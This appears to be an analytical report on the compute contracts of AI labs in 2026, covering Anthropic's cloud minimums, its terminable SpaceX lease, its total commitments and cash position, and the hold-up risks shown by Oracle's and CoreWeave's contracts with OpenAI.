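Anthropic's minimum is $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. The Microsoft minimum has grown by half since the companies announced it in November 2025. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor guide, lists the original amount as $30 billion. The Microsoft minimum runs until May 2033 according to Zinner and June 2033 according to Sean.

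### What the money buys

Each supplier provides mainly one kind of chip, with Trainium coming from Amazon and TPUs from Google. In October 2025 Google agreed to provide up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt due in 2026. The inter.capital investor page *meet the father of claude* lists about 3.5 gigawatts more from Google and Broadcom for 2027 to 2031. Microsoft's announced deal covers up to 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

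| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Yearly average | Main chips | Announced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | TPU | More than 1 GW in 2026; about 3.5 GW for 2027 to 2031, with Broadcom |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Trainium | Up to 5 GW |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | Nvidia GPU | Up to 1 GW |

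The averages are Sean's and assume that Anthropic spends evenly over each contract.

The minimums pay for much less than the announced capacity. At the prices other suppliers charge on five-year contracts, the $11.0 billion a year that Anthropic must pay Amazon would buy roughly 600 to 1,100 megawatts. Amazon may charge less for chips it designs itself, but even at half the lowest of those prices, the minimum would cover less than half of the 5 gigawatts. Anthropic has therefore committed to pay for only a small part of the Trainium capacity it has the chance to buy.

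Anthropic has also committed to extra TPU compute from Google and other providers, which it expects to use from 2028 to 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner explains that the final cost depends on the price, how much capacity arrives, how the providers deploy it, and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual obligations. This capacity may overlap with the 3.5 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2031.

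### How a shortfall payment works

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, the size of any payment it owes for the shortfall depends on how often the supplier compares spending with the minimum. Neither Google nor Amazon has published how often it does so or what the minimum is for each year.

Suppose the Amazon minimum is spread evenly, at $11.0 billion a year. Suppose also that Anthropic uses $7 billion of services in each of years three and four, because demand is weak, and $15 billion in each of years five and six, when demand recovers. In every other year it uses exactly $11 billion.

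If Amazon compares Anthropic's spending with its commitment only at the end of the ten years, Anthropic owes nothing extra, because its spending adds up to $110 billion. If Amazon compares them every year, Anthropic pays a $4 billion true-up in both year three and year four. It still pays for everything it uses in the busy years, so it pays $118 billion in all.

In general, if the minimum for year *t* is m<sub>t</sub> and Anthropic uses services worth S<sub>t</sub>, a yearly test costs it

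Σ max(m<sub>t</sub>, S<sub>t</sub>),

while a single test at the end costs

max(Σ m<sub>t</sub>, Σ S<sub>t</sub>).

Testing usage every year never costs Anthropic less than testing it once over the whole contract, and it costs more whenever extra usage in busy years would have offset shortfalls in weak ones. A real commitment schedule probably starts low and rises as new sites open, so a slump late in the contract would cost more than an early one.

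Zinner mentions "certain adjustments and exceptions" to the true-up, but their content is not public. The most natural exception would cover late delivery, since Anthropic would otherwise be paying for chips that Amazon had not installed. If Amazon had only $8 billion worth of capacity ready in year three, an adjustment could lower that year's minimum to $8 billion and the true-up from $4 billion to $1 billion.

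A minimum also affects which supplier a lab drops first. Below the minimum, using Amazon's chips more adds nothing to Anthropic's bill, so in a slump Anthropic would keep using them and give up compute it can stop paying for. It could cut short-term capacity, which made up about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, and it can give notice on its SpaceX contract from early 2027.

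For the same reason, chips that Anthropic must pay for anyway are unlikely to sit idle. If customers stopped needing them, its researchers would find other uses for them. Anthropic would then pay full price for computing it would not have bought at that price.

### The few ways out

Anthropic can leave any of the three agreements over an unrepaired material breach, and it can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. These are its only known exits. Neither Zinner nor Sean reports a right to leave because demand has fallen, a rival offers cheaper chips, or Anthropic has changed its plans.

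The Microsoft exit could soon matter. The contract began in November 2026. Sean notes that in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Microsoft did not say that any of this capacity was meant for Anthropic.

Anthropic's right to cancel a late block of capacity is useful if market prices have fallen below the contract price, because Anthropic can then rent the same capacity for less elsewhere. The right is of little use when compute is scarce, since Anthropic will still want the late block. Microsoft therefore has the most to lose from a delay when its chips are hardest to rent to someone else.

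Anthropic can end its Google and Amazon contracts over a late delivery only if the delay amounts to a material breach, a term the published accounts do not define. A supplier that is two months late and working hard to catch up could argue that it has repaired the breach. If that argument succeeded, Anthropic would remain committed until 2033 or 2036.

### Why the totals in circulation differ

The published totals for Anthropic's obligations differ mostly because they count different things.

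Kahn's total for Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft is $389.9 billion. This equals the three October minimums plus the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic might spend with SpaceX, so it combines minimums with a maximum. Kahn's "at least" $475 billion also includes smaller cloud companies, such as Nscale and Lambda, and his $750 billion adds chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026) estimated roughly $800 billion from the same October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

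Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion is the sum of $417 billion of contracts and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for extra TPUs. The $417 billion cannot be a complete count, because by the end of June Anthropic already had about $587 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not started. Forlini describes the $417 billion as contracts signed on December 31, 2025, starting in 2026 and 2027 and lasting one to 20 years. Forlini must have misread the date too, since Anthropic's commitments at the end of 2025 were only about $105 billion. The start dates and terms resemble the standard description of leases that have not begun. If the $417 billion covers only those leases, the range leaves out the cloud minimums.

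Anthropic's own totals, from November, are the most complete. Rijo reports that the first total combines purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after September 30, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | October minimums for the three cloud companies, plus the SpaceX ceiling |
| $475 billion or more | Kahn | The above, plus smaller cloud companies |
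| $542 to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts, probably leases, plus the extra TPU estimate |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic | The same, November 10 |

The $900.9 billion is the best measure of everything Anthropic has signed, but it is more than Anthropic is certain to owe. The three cloud minimums make up a little under a third of it. About half is for leases that had not yet begun, some of which may never begin. But the total probably leaves out the extra TPUs, as the table of obligations does. Adding them would bring it above $1 trillion.

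### When the money is due

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic's obligations are therefore largest in the late 2020s. After the first year, it owes about $381 billion over three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. From 2031 the average drops to about $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will presumably have signed more contracts by then. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which is roughly the amount due in the first 12 months but well short of the $117 billion a year that follows.

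Anthropic had $131.9 billion to draw on at the end of September. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its share sale, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares, so Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees. A separate private share sale, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) puts at $26 billion, closed at the same time. The September balance and the proceeds of the two sales come to about $250 billion, three and a half times what is due in the first year.

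If Anthropic stopped growing, it would run out of money around the end of 2030, by a rough calculation. At the third-quarter pace, it would collect about $288 billion by the end of that year, bringing the total with the reserve to $538 billion. Paying the $451.6 billion of commitments would leave $86 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. Those other costs came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the noncash charge for the donation program, and would total $96 billion over the same 17 quarters.

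This rough calculation leaves out taxes, new borrowing and the extra TPUs, and assumes Anthropic cancels nothing. It suggests that Anthropic can survive several years without growth, but has committed to more than its present business could support for the whole decade. The company tells investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Most of these obligations do not appear as debts on Anthropic's balance sheet because it has not yet received the capacity. The European Central Bank estimated in November 2026 that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of commitments outside their balance sheets. According to EconoTimes, the bank warned that such commitments can have the same economic effects as debt.

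### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it very little compared with what it owes for compute. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for $10.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet earned. That is about two months of sales at the third-quarter pace, and 15 percent of the compute payments due in the first year.

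So far this mismatch has helped Anthropic. In the first half of 2025, its compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue. A year later, they cost 55 percent of revenue. Zinner explains that revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance. When revenue falls, those commitments take up a larger share of it. In the third quarter, compute cost 58 percent of revenue. If competition had forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 30 percent, and customers had not used more as a result, compute would have cost 83 percent.

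Customers who are free to leave do not necessarily want to. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the past year. Revenue grew by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, even though Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had been weak relative to competitors' in the third quarter. But such fast growth is little evidence of how customers would behave in a slump, and those without long contracts can reduce their usage as easily as they increased it.

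Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering lower rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which in effect passes part of its own minimum on to them.

### How much should a lab commit to?

Anthropic accepts this risk because it would lose customers to competitors if it committed to too little capacity. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, made this point in December 2025, saying that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, because it would be unable to pay if it arranged too much capacity and demand disappointed.

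A simple model shows why a lab would commit to capacity that it may never need. A megawatt under a long contract costs *c* a year, used or not. Without the contract, the lab rents that megawatt at the short-term price *s*, but only if it turns out to need it, which happens with probability *q*. The long contract is cheaper on average when

q > c ÷ s.

At suppliers' disclosed prices for five-year and short-term contracts, the threshold lies between 24 and 47 percent. A lab that cared only about its average cost would therefore commit to some capacity it would probably not use. The model leaves out two risks. Short-term capacity may not be available at any price, which favors committing to more. But a lab that commits to too much may go bankrupt, which is worse than a high average cost and explains Amodei's caution.

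Anthropic seems to have committed to too little compute for 2026, since it had to rent so much at short-term prices. The contracts it has signed since then greatly reduce the risk of another shortage but increase the risk of unused capacity.

### Who depends on whom?

A fixed duty to pay weakens a customer's threat to take its business elsewhere. Amazon collects its $110.0 billion either way, so it has less reason to improve poor service or offer a good price on extra capacity. Amazon would still want Anthropic to spend more than the minimum and to sign another contract, but the current one lasts until 2036.

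The minimum entitles Amazon to money but gives it no say over what Anthropic runs. Amazon would gain influence only if Anthropic asked for a concession, such as a lower minimum or more time to pay. Anthropic has had no reason to ask so far. Its compute bill was running at $39 billion a year in the third quarter, more than the $34 billion a year that the three minimums average, although part of that bill went to other suppliers. In a slump, each of the three suppliers with a minimum could refuse to lower it or ask for something in return.

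The suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that its minimum makes up about 19 percent of the roughly $578 billion of orders that Amazon's cloud division had on its books at the end of September. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would have to find other users for the chips, and that is harder for some chips than for others:

- Nearly every AI company can use the Nvidia chips that Microsoft supplies.
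- Google can run its own Gemini models on spare TPUs.
- Trainium has few outside customers that could absorb gigawatts of it. OpenAI, with its commitment to 2 gigawatts, is the obvious one.

Amazon therefore probably needs Anthropic the most, even though Google has the larger contract. Amazon would have the most reason to compromise in a slump, while Google could be stricter.

The supply Anthropic is promised is harder to verify than its duty to pay. The prospectus gives the minimums to the nearest hundred million dollars, but public accounts of it mention no similarly precise delivery guarantees and no penalties for delay. The minimums still make delivery more likely, since a supplier earns nothing from them until it delivers. While compute is scarce, Anthropic seems to benefit more than its suppliers, because it pays well below the short-term price for capacity it would want anyway. If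 compute became plentiful, the suppliers would benefit more, provided Anthropic could still pay.

The payments also make it costlier for Anthropic to slow down, whatever its suppliers want. If it held back a new model for safety reasons, it would lose the revenue from that model and save almost nothing on the three contracts. Anthropic could face this choice soon. Rijo quotes a warning in the November amendment that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Meeting that definition would bring extra safety rules into force. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. The company has other reasons for that position, mainly fear of falling behind its rivals, but $117 billion a year in compute payments would make pausing alone much harder to afford.

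## Can a rival that rents out its data center take it back?

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX bind both sides much less tightly than its long commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. From early 2027, SpaceX, whose chatbot Grok competes with Claude, can take its chips back on 90 days' notice without giving a reason.

SpaceX got into AI by acquiring xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded to build Grok. xAI had built a data center called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026, that it would rent the whole facility. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the capacity as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month.

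### Why two rivals made a deal

Anthropic had run short of compute. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, while the company had planned for 10, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* notes that Anthropic had been rationing access to Claude. Colossus 1 already existed, whereas Amazon was due to add nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year and a larger deal with Google and Broadcom would not start delivering until 2027. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for its coding product on most paid plans.

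SpaceX had more chips than it could use. One analyst estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Colossus 1 was also awkward to use for training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX struggled to connect the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the site had an aging network and chips from several generations. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a famous AI customer would help the sale.

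The announcement gave no price. The same analyst expected the deal to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but two weeks later SpaceX disclosed a fee of $15 billion a year. By then the deal also included chips at its newer site, Colossus II.

### Four accounts of the terms

By the end of May there were four public accounts of the deal, two of them from Musk's posts on X. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) recorded the earlier posts, and The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* covered the later ones.

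| Date in 2026 | Account | Terms given | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6 | Anthropic's announcement | All of Colossus 1; no price, length or exit | Confirms the deal but not its terms |
| May 6 or 7 | Musk on X | SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity | Musk's claim; no published contract text supports it |
| May 20 | SpaceX's draft prospectus | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029; either side may end it on 90 days' notice | Contract terms, as SpaceX summarized them for investors |
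| Late May | Musk on X | A 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side, kept short at SpaceX's request | Musk's claim; later filings largely support it |

The last two accounts give different lengths for the deal because Musk described the shortest time it could last, about six months, while the draft prospectus gave the longest, three years. SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, allowed either side to end the deal with 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period", so it had to last at least about 180 days.

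Some evidence also supports Musk's claim that SpaceX wanted the short term. On June 1, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the company had negotiated for the termination right partly to keep its flexibility. Musk explained the same day that "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

The lawyers were explaining why SpaceX had not published the contracts. A company must file the text of a contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX argued that this one did not meet that test, because either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and SpaceX could easily find other users for the chips. The exit clause therefore helped SpaceX keep the rest of the contract secret, including any clause about harm to humanity.

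### The right to reclaim compute from a harmful AI

Roytburg points out that the press release did not mention this right, and that it may not be in the contract. Musk cannot add a term to a signed contract by posting it on X. He may have been describing a real clause, perhaps an ordinary use policy that allows suspension for harmful activity, or he may have been describing the 90-day exit in more dramatic terms.

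Once SpaceX can end the contract on 90 days' notice, a separate right to end it over harm matters much less, because SpaceX can leave without claiming that Claude has harmed anyone. A harm clause would then help SpaceX only if it allowed SpaceX to act during the initial period or to cut Anthropic off in less than 90 days. CoreWeave, by contrast, has promised OpenAI not to cut off service over misuse.

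Who decides what counts as harm would then matter a great deal. Willison assumes that Musk would decide, and calls this "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". Musk called Anthropic "evil" in February and said in May that its leaders had impressed him. He also owns a large share of a competitor, so Anthropic would have reason to doubt his motives even if he raised a real danger. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision", and gave the deal an 80 percent chance of lasting two years.

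### The agreements grow

Under the June terms, either company could have given notice to end the deal from about August. Instead they enlarged it. By the end of September its maximum value had reached $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which cites a draft of Anthropic's prospectus seen by Reuters. In the version Anthropic published on October 26, it was $120.5 billion.

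| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December. Its November 10 filing kept the same maximum and monthly fee.

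Three months at the full rate cost $9.3 billion, less than 8 percent of the $120.5 billion headline figure. Once the initial periods are over, Anthropic can count on only three more months of chips at any moment, and SpaceX on only three more months of rent.

Until then the firm part is somewhat larger. If the monthly fee is *f* and the first possible notice is *m* months away, Anthropic owes at least

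f × (m + 3).

At the start of December 2026, *m* was between one and four months, depending on the agreement and the day its initial period ends. Anthropic was therefore committed to paying roughly $12 billion to $22 billion from then on, or 10 to 18 percent of the headline figure. The range is wide because neither company has disclosed how the fee is split between the two agreements.

This calculation assumes that the notice period begins only after the initial period ends. The prospectus could also allow notice during the initial period, so that the agreement ends when that period does. Musk described the original lease as 180 days rather than 90, which supports the first interpretation.

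The price also looks more like that of a short contract than a three-year one. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips. If each drew as much power as the chips at Colossus 1, Anthropic was paying about $34 million per megawatt per year. That is not far below CoreWeave's price for contracts of three to six months, and well above its three-year and five-year prices. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the newer chips at Colossus II each draw more power.

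### What could Anthropic move in 90 days?

Anthropic could move the work it runs on SpaceX's chips fairly easily. It said it would use them mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Answering requests is easier to move between sites than training. Nvidia also makes the chips, so code written for them needs little change to run on the Nvidia chips that Microsoft and many neoclouds rent out.

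Finding enough available chips would be much harder. At the June price per megawatt, $3.1 billion a month pays for about 1,100 megawatts, slightly more than all the new capacity Amazon promised for 2026. The monthly fee has grown so much that three months of SpaceX compute now cost almost as much as all the compute Anthropic used in the third quarter.

Suppose SpaceX gave notice on both agreements at the end of March 2027. By the end of June, Anthropic could probably do some of the following:

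- Send requests to any spare chips it has at other suppliers, though it has few.
- Take chips away from research.
- Rent on short contracts elsewhere. Anthropic has the cash, but few suppliers have hundreds of megawatts free at once, and its own bids would push up the price.
- Limit how much customers may use Claude, as it did before May 2026.

Anthropic could not build a replacement in so short a time, and normally could not even order one. Contracts it has already signed would help only if their capacity arrived that spring. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic will pay about $29 billion in 2027 under the longer-term commitments in its table of obligations. A full year of SpaceX compute would cost more than that. The table leaves out leases that have not yet started, and a dollar buys more compute under a long contract. The comparison therefore overstates the shortfall that losing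 SpaceX would cause, though the shortfall would still be large.

The effect on Anthropic would also depend on what SpaceX did with the chips. If SpaceX rented them to another AI company, that company might give up capacity elsewhere, which Anthropic could then try to rent. If SpaceX used them for Grok, less compute would be on the market.

In late May, Musk wrote that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp", though the published terms don't require SpaceX to give more than 90 days. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

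### SpaceX's other tenants

The exit clause in Anthropic's contract is typical for SpaceX, which says its cloud contracts usually last three years and let either party leave on 90 days' notice. Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, and either side can end that contract on the same notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Reflection AI, a much smaller lab, agreed in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*), and its contract probably has the same exit clause.

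These similar terms suggest that SpaceX wanted flexibility over all its chips more than special leverage over Anthropic. The effect on a tenant is the same whatever SpaceX's motive, but Google rents much less from SpaceX than Anthropic does and has its own data centers and chips to fall back on.

### Which side can afford to leave?

SpaceX would lose a great deal of money if it took its data center back from Anthropic. Anthropic is the unnamed customer that supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fee has risen since. SpaceX's AI division made its first profit in the same quarter.

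In June, SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the chips. That was more convincing when the fee was $1.25 billion a month. To replace $3.1 billion, SpaceX would need more than three new customers the size of Google, or about twenty the size of Reflection. It could use the chips itself, but Grok would have to earn far more than it did in the spring to make up for the lost rent. SpaceX found Colossus 1 hard to use for training, so it would more plausibly want back the chips at Colossus II.

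SpaceX is building quickly as well. It had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). If SpaceX comes close to that, it will have little need to take back rented capacity to train Grok.

SpaceX is more likely to demand more money than to evict Anthropic. Suppose that in early 2027 SpaceX could rent the chips to others for $2.5 billion a month, and Anthropic would pay up to $4 billion rather than lose them. Both are better off continuing at any price in between. A contract with no exit would hold the price at $3.1 billion, but SpaceX can give notice and ask for $3.8 billion. If new sites later reduce Anthropic's maximum to $2.8 billion, Anthropic can give notice and ask for a discount. Musk said in June that the deal might end, or be renewed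 at a lower, equal or higher price.

The exit is valuable to Anthropic because it wants to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Its third-quarter spending on short-term compute almost exactly matches what SpaceX received from its largest customer. Neither company has connected the two figures, but both are probably mostly for the same chips. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first.

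By November, press reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. Musk replied on November 12 that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back, though he thought the opposite was more likely.

SpaceX's threat to leave will probably be strongest in the first nine months of 2027. Nearly all of Anthropic's payments for capacity that is still conditional or terminable fall after September 2027. As that capacity arrives, Anthropic will need SpaceX less. If it is late, perhaps because the developers cannot borrow, Anthropic will have to keep renting from its rival and will find it harder to refuse a higher price.

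## What happens when one side cannot keep to the contract?

Most large compute contracts allow neither side to leave without a reason, although SpaceX and Anthropic can each lawfully end theirs. A lab may still run out of money, or a supplier may finish a data center late. The other side must then decide whether to enforce the contract or accept less. Its decision depends mainly on what else it could do with what it has already built.

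### Hold-up

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who pays $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day when its price is spread over its life, and another $1,500 a day to run, so the printer breaks even. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day, so most of the $4,000 is sunk.

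If no other publisher wants the press, the printer is better off running it at any price above $2,500 than moving it. The publisher can therefore threaten to leave and demand a discount of almost $3,000. If a second publisher would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down only that far. In general, a customer paying p can press for a discount of up to

p − a,

where a is the most the supplier could earn from someone else.

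Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), calls capacity built for one customer a "dedicated asset" if the supplier would have too much capacity without that customer. He also notes that many suppliers may compete for a contract before it is signed, but once one of them has built for it, that supplier and the customer depend on each other.

A compute supplier invests in buildings and power connections, which it cannot move, and in chips, which lose value as better ones appear. A lab adapts its software to the supplier's machines and plans its next model and products around a delivery date, so it mainly loses time if the supplier fails.

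A long contract at a fixed price is meant to prevent hold-up, but it works only if the injured side would gain from enforcing it.

### The $300 billion Oracle contract

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of compute from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The two companies had announced 4.5 gigawatts of capacity that July. Spread over that capacity, the purchase works out to about $13 million per megawatt per year, a normal price for a five-year contract.

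Oracle's accounts confirm a large increase in orders. Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion in September 2025, after signing four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers, and $664 billion a year later (Oracle, 2026). Tech Jacks Solutions notes that Oracle has not disclosed OpenAI's share, but Bank of America estimated that it was more than half of the $638 billion backlog at the end of May 2026.

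Almost all of OpenAI's contract with Oracle is still ahead. According to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, an AI-assisted summary of Oracle's annual reports, no customer provided 10 percent of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026. OpenAI so paid Oracle less than $6.7 billion that year, while the reported contract would average $60 billion a year.

Fortune (2025) reported that the technology writer Ed Zitron called Oracle's contract with OpenAI one "that neither party can fulfill". He thought Oracle could not build the data centers in time and OpenAI could not raise the money. Oracle has since partly answered the first objection by delivering 850 megawatts to its AI customers in a single quarter, almost three times as much as the quarter before. At that pace, Oracle would need about 16 months to deliver 4.5 gigawatts, but it also has other customers to supply.

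According to Trefis' *3 Key Risks That Could Drag Down Oracle Stock* (2026), Oracle's shares fell about 5 percent in April 2026 on reports that OpenAI had missed its user and revenue targets and that its chief financial officer worried about paying for future computing contracts.

### What Oracle has sunk

Oracle does not report separately what it has borrowed and leased for OpenAI, so these figures cover its whole business.

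| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term borrowing | $85.3 billion (May 2025) | $100.0 billion (November 2025) |
| Long-term operating lease liabilities | $11.5 billion (May 2025) | $18.5 billion (February 2026) |
| Capital spending | $21.2 billion (year to May 2025) | $55.7 billion (year to May 2026) |

The borrowing and the earlier lease figure come from Oracle's quarterly report for November 2025, the later lease figure from PortfolioSavvy's *Operating Lease, Liability, Noncurrent of ORACLE CORP*, and the capital spending figure from Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*.

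Oracle's largest obligation, $248 billion of leases that had not started as of its November 2025 report, is not on its balance sheet. Nearly all of the leases are for data centers and cloud capacity, and their terms are 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI's contract runs for five years, Oracle will still owe rent on the buildings for at least a decade after the contract ends. Oracle warns investors that it may not find new tenants on acceptable terms if a customer fails to pay or renew.

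Oracle has raised a lot of money to fund construction. In March 2026 it told investors that it planned to raise up to $50 billion. By the end of May, it had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its fiscal year, and it expected to issue no more debt in 2026. It sold another $20 billion of shares over the summer. In November it raised a further $20 billion, including debt it had not expected to issue.

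In February, Fortune (2026) reported that investors were already watching the price of insurance against an Oracle default for early signs of trouble across the AI industry.

### Reported changes to the sites

Reports of changes to the Oracle project have mostly concerned dates and places:

- In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials. Oracle replied that no site it needed for the contract was late.
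- The same month, the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not finance a $10 billion site in Michigan. Oracle said that the developer had chosen another investor and that the project was on schedule.
- In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their main site in Abilene, Texas, after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle disputed the report. According to Bloomberg, Meta was considering taking the space.
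- In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice, claiming relief for events beyond its control, to the Blue Owl unit developing Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Prior (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning*, describes the project as a 2.45-gigawatt campus for OpenAI and blames a delayed pipeline.

None of these reports gave a new total for the contract.

The New Mexico notice shows how a cloud company and its landlord can split the costs of a delay. *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (Reuters, 2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for securing the power. Oracle pays Blue Owl a lower rent during development and a higher one after completion. The notice extends the lower-rent period, so Blue Owl will start collecting the higher rent later, but still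 for the full number of years.

The difference in rent seems small. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project and earns 9 percent on it during development, rising to about 11 percent afterward, so a year's delay would cost it roughly $60 million of return. Oracle also pays the project's debt costs. If OpenAI pays nothing until the site opens, a long delay would hurt Oracle more than Blue Owl, its landlord.

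In New Mexico, Oracle pays rent during development, which is less favorable than the arrangement its managers described in December 2025. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Oracle Is Having Its Own 'Code Red' AI Moment* (2025), lease payments generally start only when a site is finished, and Oracle buys the equipment late in construction. Both practices reduce how much money Oracle has sunk into a site at any moment, but they did not fully protect it in New Mexico.

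Oracle said on the day of the Reuters report that Project Jupiter remained on schedule, so the notice may have been a precaution. In November, Oracle declared the OpenAI contract fully funded. It added that the Abilene site was nearly complete and that the next large site, in Shackelford County, Texas, was due to receive its first Nvidia racks within weeks. Oracle was describing its own ability to build, so the statement is no assurance that OpenAI can pay.

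### CoreWeave's late data center

CoreWeave announced deals with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, about $22.4 billion in all. *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reported that the March deal also gave OpenAI a stake in CoreWeave.

In November 2025 CoreWeave told investors that an outside developer was late with a data center, and it lowered the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the year by $150 million. The unnamed customer had agreed to later delivery and a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that a site in Denton, Texas, meant for OpenAI, had fallen behind after bad weather stopped builders from pouring concrete.

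If OpenAI was that customer, the delay hurt both companies. CoreWeave received its money later and had to keep paying interest in the meantime. OpenAI did not pay for the missing capacity, but it had to wait for chips during a shortage. Neither company has disclosed whether CoreWeave also paid a penalty.

A customer can normally ask for several remedies when capacity arrives late:

- It pays nothing until delivery, and the term moves back. This is what CoreWeave's customer accepted.
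- It receives a fixed credit for each day of delay, which saves both sides from arguing about the actual loss.
- It may cancel the late capacity, as Anthropic can with Microsoft.
- It sues for the extra cost of renting a replacement, up to any cap in the contract.

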